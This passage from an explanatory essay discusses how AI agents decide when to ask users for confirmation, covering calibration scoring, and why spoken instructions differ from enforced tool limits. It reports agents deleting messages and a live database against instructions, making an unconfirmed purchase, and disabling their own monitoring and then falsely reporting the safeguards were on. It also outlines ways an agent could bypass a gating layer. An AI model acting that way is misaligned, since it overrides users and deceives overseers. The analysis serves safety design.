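An agent can fail to ask a necessary question or ask an unnecessary one. Suppose an agent receives 100 requests, of which 20 are too vague to carry out safely. It asks about 12 of the 20 vague requests and 8 of the 80 clear ones, so it misses 40% of the necessary questions and asks needlessly about 10% of the clear requests. Its total of 20 questions matches the number of vague requests, so the total alone doesn't reveal either kind of error. For the same reason, the fact that Claude Code stops to ask more often on complex tasks is only weak evidence that it asks when it should.

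In 2025, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested programming agents for both kinds of error. They shortened detailed descriptions of software faults, leaving out important information. Some agents had only the short version, while others could also question a simulated user who had the full one. The agents struggled to tell complete descriptions from incomplete ones, but when they did ask about the incomplete ones, they got useful information and fixed considerably more faults.

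The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones may be better at recognising what is missing. The simulated user was also more helpful than most real people, because it answered every question immediately. Still, the experiment distinguishes an agent's ability to use an answer from its ability to recognise that it needs one. A developer who tested only the first skill would overestimate an agent that lacked the second.

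An agent could also estimate its chance of success and ask whenever the estimate is low. This works only if it is usually more confident on tasks where it succeeds than on tasks where it fails. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 1 means it always was, and guessing would score about 0.5.

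Suppose an agent attempts six tasks. It succeeds at four, with confidence of 95%, 90%, 85% and 70%, and fails at two, with confidence of 80% and 60%. Pairing each success with each failure gives eight pairs. The success has the higher confidence in seven of them, so the agent scores 0.875. If the agent had asked for help whenever its confidence was below 82%, it would have asked about both failures and one success. With a limit of 65%, it would have asked no needless questions but missed one of the failures. The designer should choose between these limits based on how harmful a failure would be.

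With a lower score, the designer would generally have to accept more missed failures or more needless questions, though a particular limit might work just as well. Newer agents haven't improved on this measure in every kind of task, and Rabanser and colleagues say predictability and consistency need immediate research.

Even an agent with perfect confidence estimates would fail to ask some necessary questions, because the chance of doing something well isn't the same as the chance that the user wants it done. The agent in the OpenClaw study could have been 99% sure that its email to the professor was accurate and polite, and it should still have asked before sending it. It needed to estimate whether the student had given it the final decision. Tests that score only whether a task succeeded can't measure how well an agent judges this.

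### Why an instruction to ask is not a limit

Users can tell an agent to ask, but it may not comply. The safety researcher whose agent deleted messages from her inbox had told it to ask, and telling it to stop didn't work either. Rabanser and colleagues cite two other cases. Replit's programming assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the required user confirmation.

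Yan concludes from the inbox incident that an instruction in everyday language isn't necessarily an enforced boundary. The instruction is part of the text a model receives, and makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. It may lose its influence or disappear in a long conversation. The model may also follow the instruction but interpret "acting" as excluding archiving or unsubscribing.

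A small failure rate can matter a lot when an agent takes many actions. Suppose an agent obeys an instruction to ask before deleting anything 99% of the time, and each deletion is independent of the others. Over 200 deletions, the probability that it deletes something without asking at least once is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An enforced limit doesn't depend on what the model decides, so it would still apply if the agent lost its instructions. Yan's system for applying users' rules sits between the agent and its tools. When the agent requests a tool, the system looks up what that tool can do and finds the user's rules for it. If several rules apply, it uses the strictest. It then passes the request on, refuses it or asks the user. It also asks when there is no rule or when it's unclear what the tool does.

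Such a limit can also fail. Yan's system classifies tools from details their suppliers provide, so a hostile supplier could disguise a dangerous tool. The system also considers what a tool can do in general rather than what a particular request would do, so if one tool can both save drafts and send emails, it might ask before saving every draft. And it can only stop requests that pass through it, so an agent that could delete messages by running its own program might avoid the check.

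The agent must also be unable to change the limit. In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (Collins, 2026) reports that one of them then falsely claimed the safeguards were still on. OpenAI thought the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

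A rule to ask when in doubt might not have helped in these cases. If the agents really took their instructions as permission, they may have had no doubts to ask about. The denial is a separate problem. Under OpenAI's new rules, models should be truthful about what they know, what they do and what they are uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A user could treat an agent's failure to ask as a misunderstanding and correct it, but only if the agent later reported what it had done. If the report is false, somebody has to find out what happened from a record the agent can't change.

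Two cases can't show how common this behaviour is, and OpenAI had more to report because it was looking for it. But they show why it matters where a safeguard is placed. If an agent can switch off its own monitoring, the monitoring depends on the agent's judgement, much as an instruction does.

OpenAI's 2025 rules included a way for software to enforce some of an agent's promises. They called for the scope of autonomy to be a structured, machine-readable record, with entries for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. For the London trip, the payment system could refuse any booking that took the total above $4,000, whatever the model had concluded about the user's wishes. But the model would still have to interpret "find a hotel near Canary Wharf", because no simple check can determine whether a hotel 20 minutes away is near enough.

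Users of Electric Elves ended up with a similar arrangement. Friday's calculations generally worked well, but people sometimes wanted a guarantee that it would leave a particular decision to them. Scerri and colleagues therefore added safety constraints that let a user forbid or require an action, whatever the calculation recommended. For instance, a user could stop Friday from ever cancelling a meeting with the director, but still let it decide when to ask about lunch.
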